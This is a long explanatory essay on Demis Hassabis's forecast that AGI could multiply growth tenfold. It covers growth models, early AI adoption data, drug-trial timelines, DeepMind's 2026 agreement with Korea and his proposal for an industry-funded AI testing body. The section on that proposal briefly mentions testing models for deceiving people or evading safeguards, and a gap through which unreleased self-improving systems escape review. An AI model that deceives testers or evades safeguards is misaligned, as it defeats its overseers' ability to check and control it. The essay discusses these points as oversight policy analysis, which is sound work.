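Several economists noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. This is a fair reason for doubt, but a forecaster in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 2%. Their forecast for the labour force is harder to defend. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed only half of that fall to AI. One would expect a larger effect if machines could do nearly every job as cheaply and reliably as people for twenty years. Some of the respondents may not have fully imagined the scenario, and to that extent Hassabis has a point.

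### Machines that can build more machines

The case for very fast growth starts with the scarcity of workers. A building firm that buys a second excavator also needs a second driver, and the economy cannot produce drivers as quickly as excavators. If machines could drive themselves, this limit would disappear.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, express the extreme case as

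Y = AK + BL.

*Y* is annual output. *K* is the stock of capital, which includes chips and robots as well as buildings, and *A* is what each unit of capital can produce in a year without human help. *L* is the number of workers, and *B* is what each produces in a year. The plus sign matters most because it means that machines and people can do the same work, so an extra machine adds output even if nobody is free to operate it. In today's economy, capital and labour depend on each other, so adding more of only one soon stops being worthwhile.

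Suppose people reinvest a share *s* of output in new machines, and a share *d* of the existing machines wears out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, the economy grows at a rate of

*sA* − *d*.

With 5% of machines wearing out each year, this gives the following growth rates.

| Yearly output from $100 of capital | Growth if people reinvest 20% | Growth if people reinvest 40% |
|---|---|---|
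| $40 | 3% | 11% |
| $80 | 11% | 27% |
| $160 | 27% | 59% |

Income that grows by 27% a year rises elevenfold in a decade, which is probably the best reading of what Hassabis means. But the table's top left figure, which uses roughly today's American ratios of output to capital and of investment to output, is only 3%. Explosive growth therefore takes more than replacing every worker. The machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce, or people must reinvest much more. AI chips also go out of date quickly. If 20% of machines needed replacing each year instead of 5%, every figure in the table would be 15 percentage points lower.

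Growth could still speed up from a slow start, because AI can also do research. Better designs raise *A*, so each machine builds more machines. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. With AI researchers, an economy can turn extra output into extra research, even though its human population can supply only so many researchers, however rich it becomes.

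New ideas may get harder to find as research advances. But progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out that growth keeps accelerating if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite on a particular date. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as very fast growth until something outside the equations stops it.

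The financial part of the loop doesn't depend on growth in the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that output can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company. The company spends that revenue on more compute, trains a better model and earns more revenue. This is already happening, and it could speed up AI a good deal before national statistics recorded much change.

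People often object that the Earth would run out of resources. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources account for less than 5% of the economy, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. In one of their models resources are fixed, and growth settles at

*t* / (1 − *α*),

where *t* is the rate of technical progress and *α* is the share of income that goes to whatever people can accumulate. Today that means capital, with a share of about a third, so technical progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced workers, only resources would be fixed. With their share at 5%, *α* would be 95% and the same progress would give growth of 20%. This assumes that producers can keep economising on scarce resources at a steady rate. If something essential has no substitute, it eventually limits everything else.

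### When 90% of the work is nearly free

Many economists think the economy is full of things with no good substitute. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, and the quality of its other parts could not make up for that failure. Economists call such components weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens when some tasks become free and others don't change. Total output rises by a factor of

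(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

Here *s* is the share of all spending that goes to the tasks that become free. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At 1, an unlimited amount could make up for any shortage. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3.

Suppose that out of every $100, people spend $90 on tasks that AI learns to do for almost nothing. The other $10 pays for work that still needs a person, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a patient with dementia overnight. AI could draw up any number of wiring plans, but electricians would still rewire the same number of buildings. With *s* at 0.9 and *σ* at 0.3, output would rise by a factor of 10^0.43, or about 2.7, even though nine tenths of the work had become almost free. Nearly all spending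 would shift to the remaining tenth, because the rest would cost almost nothing.

This result assumes that the people and machines that used to do the $90 of work do nothing afterwards, because the formula leaves everything else unchanged. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, ten times as much effort would go into those tasks, and the gain would also be ten times larger.

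| How easily tasks substitute (*σ*) | Gain if freed workers and machines stay idle | Gain if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The true figure lies somewhere between the last two columns, as does the elevenfold rise when *σ* is 0.3. An accountant cannot rewire a building the week after losing a job, but many accountants could learn to within a few years. So the result depends a good deal on retraining and on whether many people can learn the remaining tasks.

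The 90% is a share of spending, not of tasks. If AI took over 90% of tasks but those tasks made up only half of spending, the gain without any workers moving would be just 35%. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and find that making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by no more than about 2%. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, the gain is about 19%.

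The 19% figure, sometimes quoted as the likely effect of AI, isn't a fair test of Hassabis's claim because it leaves out working robots, which he counts as part of AGI. It also leaves out any new ideas that the free cognitive work would produce.

### How long the last tasks take

How fast the economy changes then depends on how quickly AI and robots take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

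In the first scenario, machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second, every machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

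Even in the faster simulation, income only about doubles between 2030 and 2040. That would match the mildest version of the tenfold claim but fall far short of an elevenfold rise. Growth in the slower simulation does eventually approach 19% a year, though, which is close to what Hassabis seems to have in mind. Jones and Tonetti disagree with him more about how long the economy will take to reach such growth than about whether it could.

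The slower simulation assumes that AI will be like earlier machines, which Hassabis denies. The measurements behind both simulations are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list and date the tasks people had automated since 1950, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and workers drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

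Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the same work to illustrate the divide, and attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks and still find explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Both groups therefore accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how long they last. The historical record supports the economists' view. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, cars, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. However, none of those inventions could take over the work of inventing, and Jones thinks it "distinctly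 possible" that AI will make growth accelerate.

Some of the remaining limits are physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a proof that if even one essential physical task can never be automated, human work persists however much computing power the economy has. Capable robots would remove many such limits, but somebody has to build the robots and the factories, mines and power stations that supply them. An economy that grew elevenfold in a decade would need five and a half times as much energy, even if each dollar of output took half as much energy as before. Sunlight could supply that energy, but capturing it takes panels, cables, land and permits. In the survey, some economists said that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

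Companies and laws also change slowly. Firms took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Models of growth mostly leave out such delays. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, includes some bottlenecks between tasks, but its first version omits regulations that keep AI out of certain occupations. Licensing rules for doctors and lawyers could delay the gains by years, even where the technology works. Competition speeds up change, since a firm that runs on AI at a tenth of the cost doesn't need to wait for its rivals to reorganise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, also lists factors unrelated to AI that could slow growth, such as ageing populations and trade wars. These might take a percentage point or so off growth, which matters if the forecast is 3% but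 hardly at all if it is 27%.

### What had shown up by late 2026

Korinek and Patrick McKelvey calculated in May 2026 that buyers were spending about $250 billion a year on AI computing power, as Conversable Economist (2026) reports. Even if all of it had been spent in the United States, that would be less than 1% of American GDP. GDP also misses part of the growth in AI because it counts what people pay, and buyers get more computing for the same money as chips become more efficient.

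Businesses are adopting AI gradually. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 16% of employees use it daily. If AI made those employees 10% more productive, and nobody else, total output would rise by 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is about half a point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

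The clearest signs of change are in hiring. A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report lists AI only as a possible cause, and some firms had also overhired during the pandemic.

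Young workers seem to have lost the most. A study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the gap had widened to 19%, but still found no widespread displacement. Danish researchers found a similar fall among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may explain part of it.

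The tenfold claim is about what happens after AGI, so these figures are more useful as evidence about speed. Language models have been widely available since the end of 2022, and four years later most American firms still don't use AI. If AGI spread at that pace, much of Hassabis's decade would pass before most companies had it. It might spread faster, because companies need to reorganise less for a system that can do a whole job than for one that helps with parts of it.

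### Drug discovery as a test

Hassabis's favourite example of what AI can do for the world is medicine, and his drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, is a test of whether he is right. At Stanford he said he hoped the company would cut drug discovery "from years to months", and perhaps one day to weeks, and reduce the cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised another $5 billion. It reported positive preclinical results (from before any tests in people) for cancer and immune diseases. Hassabis said the money would help drive its first drug programmes "towards clinical trials", so the company had evidently not started one. In October The Paper reported that the company planned to apply for and begin its first trial by the end of 2026, about six weeks after the funding announcement.

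A short delay would mean little, but the company has taken five years from its founding to get close to a first trial, which is not yet "months". The comparison is a little unfair, because the company spent much of that time building its software. The time its tenth drug takes will be a better measure.

Drug trials come after discovery, and AI can do less to shorten them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises how trials usually proceed, using figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator.

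| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe at scale? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares gives about a 6% chance that a drug entering trials passes all three phases, which take roughly two to seven years. The regulator then reviews the results.

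Suppose a drug now takes five years to discover, six to test and one to review. If AI cut the five years to three months, the total would fall from 12 years to a little over seven. Discovery would be twenty times faster, but the whole process would be less than twice as fast. Even if a very capable AI designs a cancer drug, it takes time to find out whether the drug helps people live longer.

AI could help more by raising the success rate. If better design doubled the pass rate in both Phase 2 and Phase 3, about 25% of drugs would get through instead of 6%, or about four times as many. Companies could also test more drugs at once, if they could find enough patients. Together, these changes might increase the number of new medicines tenfold, even if each one still took years.

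As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. One earlier candidate was dropped in Phase 1 and another failed in Phase 2. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that extra decades of healthy life from faster medical progress could be worth more to people than AI's effect on GDP. But new drugs would still have to go through the same trials. If AGI arrived in 2029 and designed an excellent drug that year, trials of ordinary length would end between about 2031 and 2036. Hassabis's decade would allow time for one generation of such drugs, and perhaps for a second designed using results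 from the first.

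## What Korea agreed to, and what governments were urged to do

The agreement Hassabis signed on the day of his forecast is mostly about helping Korean scientists use existing AI tools. It supports K-Moonshot, the science ministry's programme for making research more productive with AI. According to Yi, the government wants Korea's research productivity to rank fifth in the world by 2030. By 2035 it wants to use AI to address 12 national missions in areas including biotechnology, energy, space and semiconductors.

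### The memorandum

The ministry and DeepMind plan joint research in life sciences, weather and climate, and "AI scientists", which are systems that help with research itself. Much of the work will centre on a new National AI for Science Center. Google DeepMind names five systems that Korean researchers might use:

- AlphaFold, which more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use.
- AlphaGenome, which helps scientists understand how mutations in human DNA affect what genes do.
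- AlphaEvolve, the agent that designs algorithms.
- WeatherNext, which could help Korea prepare for extreme weather and run renewable power more efficiently.
- AI co-scientist, a group of agents that suggest and check hypotheses.

The two sides also intend to study safeguards for AI models and discuss testing methods with Korea's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI risks. The Asia Business Daily reports that Bae, the science minister, explained this by saying that AI was penetrating deeply into hacking and security, and that he mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model.

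Memorandums like this are usually not legally binding, and neither side announced a budget or a penalty for failing to deliver. Still, some of the plans are firmer than others.

| Plan | How the two sides described it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Campus in Seoul | Google "will establish" it | Whether it opens in 2026 |
| Joint working group | Video meetings every quarter and one meeting in person a year | Whether they meet |
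| Safety research | DeepMind "will collaborate" with the institute | Little, since they named no project |
| Research with Seoul National University, the science university KAIST and three biology hubs | DeepMind will "begin by exploring" it | Nothing definite yet |
| Internships for Korean students | DeepMind is "exploring" them | Nothing definite yet |

Press reports sometimes made the plans sound firmer than DeepMind did. DigitalToday, for example, wrote that the two sides would provide internships. The ministry's language was also cautious. *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that the two sides "will explore practical cooperation".

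Many Korean scientists were already using AlphaFold before the agreement, so the agreement adds most if it brings them newer models or time with the people who build them. Whether it does depends largely on the campus.

### The AI Campus and the ten researchers

DeepMind describes the campus as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices". Reuters reporters Kim and Jin reported that Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, called it the first of its kind in the world for Google, and The Next Web repeated the claim in its headline, *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus*. But according to The Asia Business Daily's account of the same briefing, he said it would be the first outside the UK.

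The ministry gave the most concrete description, saying Google would completely remodel its existing start-up campus in the Gangnam district, with about 2,000 square metres of space, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*. This plan fits DeepMind's description if Google counts the start-up campus among its Seoul offices.

Seoul may be the first place outside Britain to get what Google calls an AI Campus, but it isn't the first foreign city where Google has brought its AI researchers together with local scientists. Seven weeks earlier, Google had opened an AI centre in Berlin, which Matias (2026) called a hub for researchers from DeepMind and other parts of Google (*We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin*). DeepMind had also announced a larger presence in Singapore (Ibrahim, 2025, *We're expanding our presence in Singapore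 to advance AI*).

Reports also disagree about whether Hassabis accepted Korea's request that Google send at least ten people. Yi quotes Kim as saying both that Hassabis "instantly accepted" the request and that he agreed to "actively consider" sending researchers. Reuters reported only that he would consider it. All these versions come from Kim's briefing, so multiple reports of an acceptance aren't independent evidence for it. DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention the ten people. Hassabis probably reacted warmly without making a firm commitment.

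By December the new science centre was the clearest sign of progress, although it is a Korean government project that DeepMind only agreed to work with. Asia Business Daily's *From Research Planning to Experimentation and Administration* reports that in August the centre was inviting the public to enter a competition for ideas about research agents. Google had promised to open the campus during 2026, but no opening seems to have been announced by early December. If the ten researchers are coming, they will probably come once the campus opens.

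Changes at DeepMind could make the rest harder to deliver. In August Google moved key DeepMind researchers, including the Nobel-winning team, to Gemini and other products, according to 김 (2026), in *[SW키트] 구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여*. Korea had signed up largely for DeepMind's scientific work. Hassabis also gave up daily control of DeepMind that month, though he can presumably still help as Alphabet's chief scientist.

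### Memory chips

Google also wants things from Korea. Asia Today's *Google DeepMind CEO meets South Korean business leaders* (2026) reports that industry observers thought Hassabis's talks with the heads of Samsung and SK, the day after the signing, were probably about securing memory chips. These include high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. He may have discussed robots, vehicles and home appliances with Hyundai and LG.

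Observers inferred this, and none of the companies confirmed it. It is plausible, though, because Hassabis considers compute the main bottleneck on the way to AGI, and an AI processor is of little use without enough fast memory. It would also give Korea more bargaining power than the memorandum suggests. If Korean companies make a part that Google struggles to buy, the government is in a good position to ask for the ten researchers and early access to models that it wants.

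The visit may also have led to ordinary business. Hassabis reportedly discussed cooperation with the Samsung division that makes phones and appliances. In July, Google Cloud agreed to provide that division with a dedicated cloud system and Gemini-based agents, according to *구글 클라우드, 삼성전자 DX부문 '에이전틱 AI 혁신' 맡는다* (한, 2026). The two companies were already partners, so they might have made this deal without the visit.

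### Jobs and basic income

President Lee opened his meeting with Hassabis by asking whether AI would really benefit human welfare, or could end up attacking people or threatening world peace. The Asia Business Daily quotes this exchange, along with Hassabis's answers about medicine and safeguards. Their comments on jobs and money are known only from Kim's briefing.

According to Kim, the president said Korea needed to prepare for unemployment caused by AI. Hassabis answered that the effect on jobs was hard to predict, but that governments should consider new economic models that redefine work and redistribute wealth. The president said he had been talking for more than 20 years about basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and asked whether the time for it had come. Kim said Hassabis agreed it was necessary.

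Kim works for a president who has long supported basic income, so he had a reason to make the agreement sound complete. Hassabis is more cautious in his July essay, where he asks what new economic models people will need but doesn't recommend one, and says technologists alone should not settle such questions.

Kim said Hassabis also suggested that the state could provide housing, education, transport and health care while keeping some role for markets, and that it could link support for workers to increases in robot productivity.

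How affordable a basic income is depends heavily on how much the economy grows, which is disputed. In Korea, paying everyone $3,600 a year would take about 10% of national income. If average income doubled, the same payment would take 5%, and if it rose elevenfold, less than 1%. The payment would be difficult to fund if AI displaced many workers before it made the country much richer, because the money would have to come from an economy about as large as today's.

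Public services have an advantage over cash if AI makes some things cheap but not others. A family's cash payment might buy plenty of software and legal advice but not a flat in Seoul or a night nurse. Providing housing and nursing directly would protect the family from high prices, but the state would still have to build the flats and find the nurses.

### The July proposal

President Lee and Hassabis also agreed in April that the world lacked adequate rules for AI safety. Hassabis said that commercial competition and rivalry between the United States and China made international rules hard to establish, and that countries such as Korea, Britain and Singapore urgently needed to cooperate. But the plan he published on 14 July begins in Washington.

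In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

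He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. A contributor to Lawfare had already suggested the model for AI in April, and Google had adopted it in a policy paper in June.

Under the plan, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them as AI improved. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

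Developers of frontier models would at first submit them for review voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. The body would initially design the tests with the laboratories, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before being released in the United States.

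"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a laboratory could hand over a model a week before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. A mandatory version would need a minimum, or testers could run out of time.

A larger gap is that the review starts only when a company wants to release a model. Hassabis writes that people will need safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves, but a laboratory could use an unreleased system of this kind for months to build its successor. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose closing this gap by giving testers access to models that companies use only internally.

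Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". He doesn't specify who would decide this or what would trigger it. Federal supervision could be important because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production. A slowdown would also delay AGI, so his forecast partly depends on governments not using this power.

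The heads of the other two leading laboratories wanted different institutions, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block releases from the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models as leverage. Some researchers wanted to go further than all three lab heads. Their "Plan A" calls for countries to delay superintelligence together, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

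### Objections and replies

Many critics doubted that a body funded by AI companies would be strict with them. FINRA's record gives the critics some support. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found at least 13 brokerages that deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms. In the first year, FINRA applied the label to none. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it isn't neutral. But Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has also said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

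Hassabis told Axios that most of the board's seats would go to independent experts, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. This is a weaker reply than it seems, because FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues instead want to stop companies from funding the people who define what "safe" means, though companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

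A related worry is that the rules would protect the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to comply. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models reduces much of this worry, because a start-up would face the review only once it had built one of the world's best models. By then it would probably have spent far more on chips than compliance would cost.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety research organisation, criticised the voluntary start. Kahn quotes him as saying that he understood the practical argument for it, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis writes only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so a company that wanted to delay could always argue that the tests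 were not yet good enough. A fixed date for deciding on mandatory rules would help prevent such delays.

A laboratory that volunteered for the review could also lose some of its lead over open models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that this lead was roughly three months, so a one-month launch delay would erase a third of it. The laboratory might accept the delay if its rivals also volunteered, but not for long if they didn't.

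Hassabis has since said that the wrong regulation would be worse than none. That is a reasonable argument for trying out tests before making them compulsory, since a bad test could keep useful models off the market and give false confidence in dangerous ones. It doesn't justify a trial period with no end date.

Hassabis's plan, as written, would give other countries little say. Nguyen and colleagues expect that allies in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Brussels will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and suggest reserving seats for them. Hassabis calls his plan a starting point for shared standards. But if American rules come first, Korea may end up commenting on tests that others have already designed, which is a smaller role than he described to President Lee in April.

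The body's reach would also be limited. A rule about the American market would give foreign companies that want American customers a reason to comply. But as Kahn notes, it would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army. It would do little about a model that people could download from a server abroad. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control.

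Some of the objections are legal. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, had recently argued in a court case that FINRA itself violates the US Constitution's rules for appointing officials. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC has gradually taken over decisions that self-regulators used to make. These problems would matter most in the mandatory stage, when a private body could shut a company out of the market.

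### What came of the plan

The proposal won unusual praise from competitors. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Their support made the plan easier to adopt, but it is weak evidence that the plan would restrain them. Companies that had just seen the government freeze a rival's models overnight had good reason to prefer a predictable review that they helped design.

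Hassabis had briefed the administration before he published his essay, and planned to lobby for the plan in Washington the following week, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but President Trump had not yet reviewed the idea, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

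Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. On 3 September, Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as "reportedly considering" it. That left less than four months to create an organisation, hire scarce experts and write tests. The government's testing centre was also unsettled, since its director had resigned in July after about three months in the job.

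The US government was already reviewing models. An executive order had set up a voluntary scheme, which the law firm Crowell & Moring called the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market so far in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. In August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the White House was in effect licensing new models, in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. If that is right, the body Hassabis proposed would mainly have replaced improvised control with published rules.

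### Steps that make sense even if the date is wrong

A government doesn't have to decide whether Hassabis is right before it acts. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if AGI arrived by 2031. It is worth taking if the chance of AGI by then is greater than

*C* / *L*.

Ege Erdil's forecast implies a roughly 27% chance of AGI within five years, and Hassabis's "very good chance" might mean 75%. Both men should support a measure that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, but only Hassabis should support one that costs half. The date therefore matters mainly for expensive measures and for those that are useful only if AGI comes.

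Most of Korea's agreement is cheap and useful whether or not Hassabis is right. Better predictions of protein structures help biologists whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2050. Internships may even be more valuable if he is wrong, because a student who starts one in 2027 might lead a research group by about 2037, and human research leaders will probably be more valuable then if AGI has not arrived.

Testing frontier models also makes sense on either view, because the hacking abilities that alarmed Washington in 2026 came from systems that Hassabis doesn't consider AGI. His proposal doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive, since the rules would apply once a model passes a threshold. Testers take years to train, which is a reason to start training them before anyone knows the date. Korea could build up its own AI Safety Institute without waiting for Washington, and would then have more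 to offer if the Americans did invite allies to help write the tests.

The power to coordinate a slowdown has few drawbacks until someone uses it, but using it would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. A government that thinks AGI is decades away should therefore demand stronger evidence of danger before it agrees to a slowdown.

The timing of AGI matters most for a basic income large enough to live on. If Korea introduced one in 2027 and AGI took until 2045, taxpayers would fund it for 18 years without the growth that was supposed to make it affordable. Parliament could instead pass a law now that starts payments when employment falls below a set level and raises them as output per worker grows. Hassabis's suggestion of tying workers' support to the productivity of robots works similarly, because the payments would stay small until the robots produced more.
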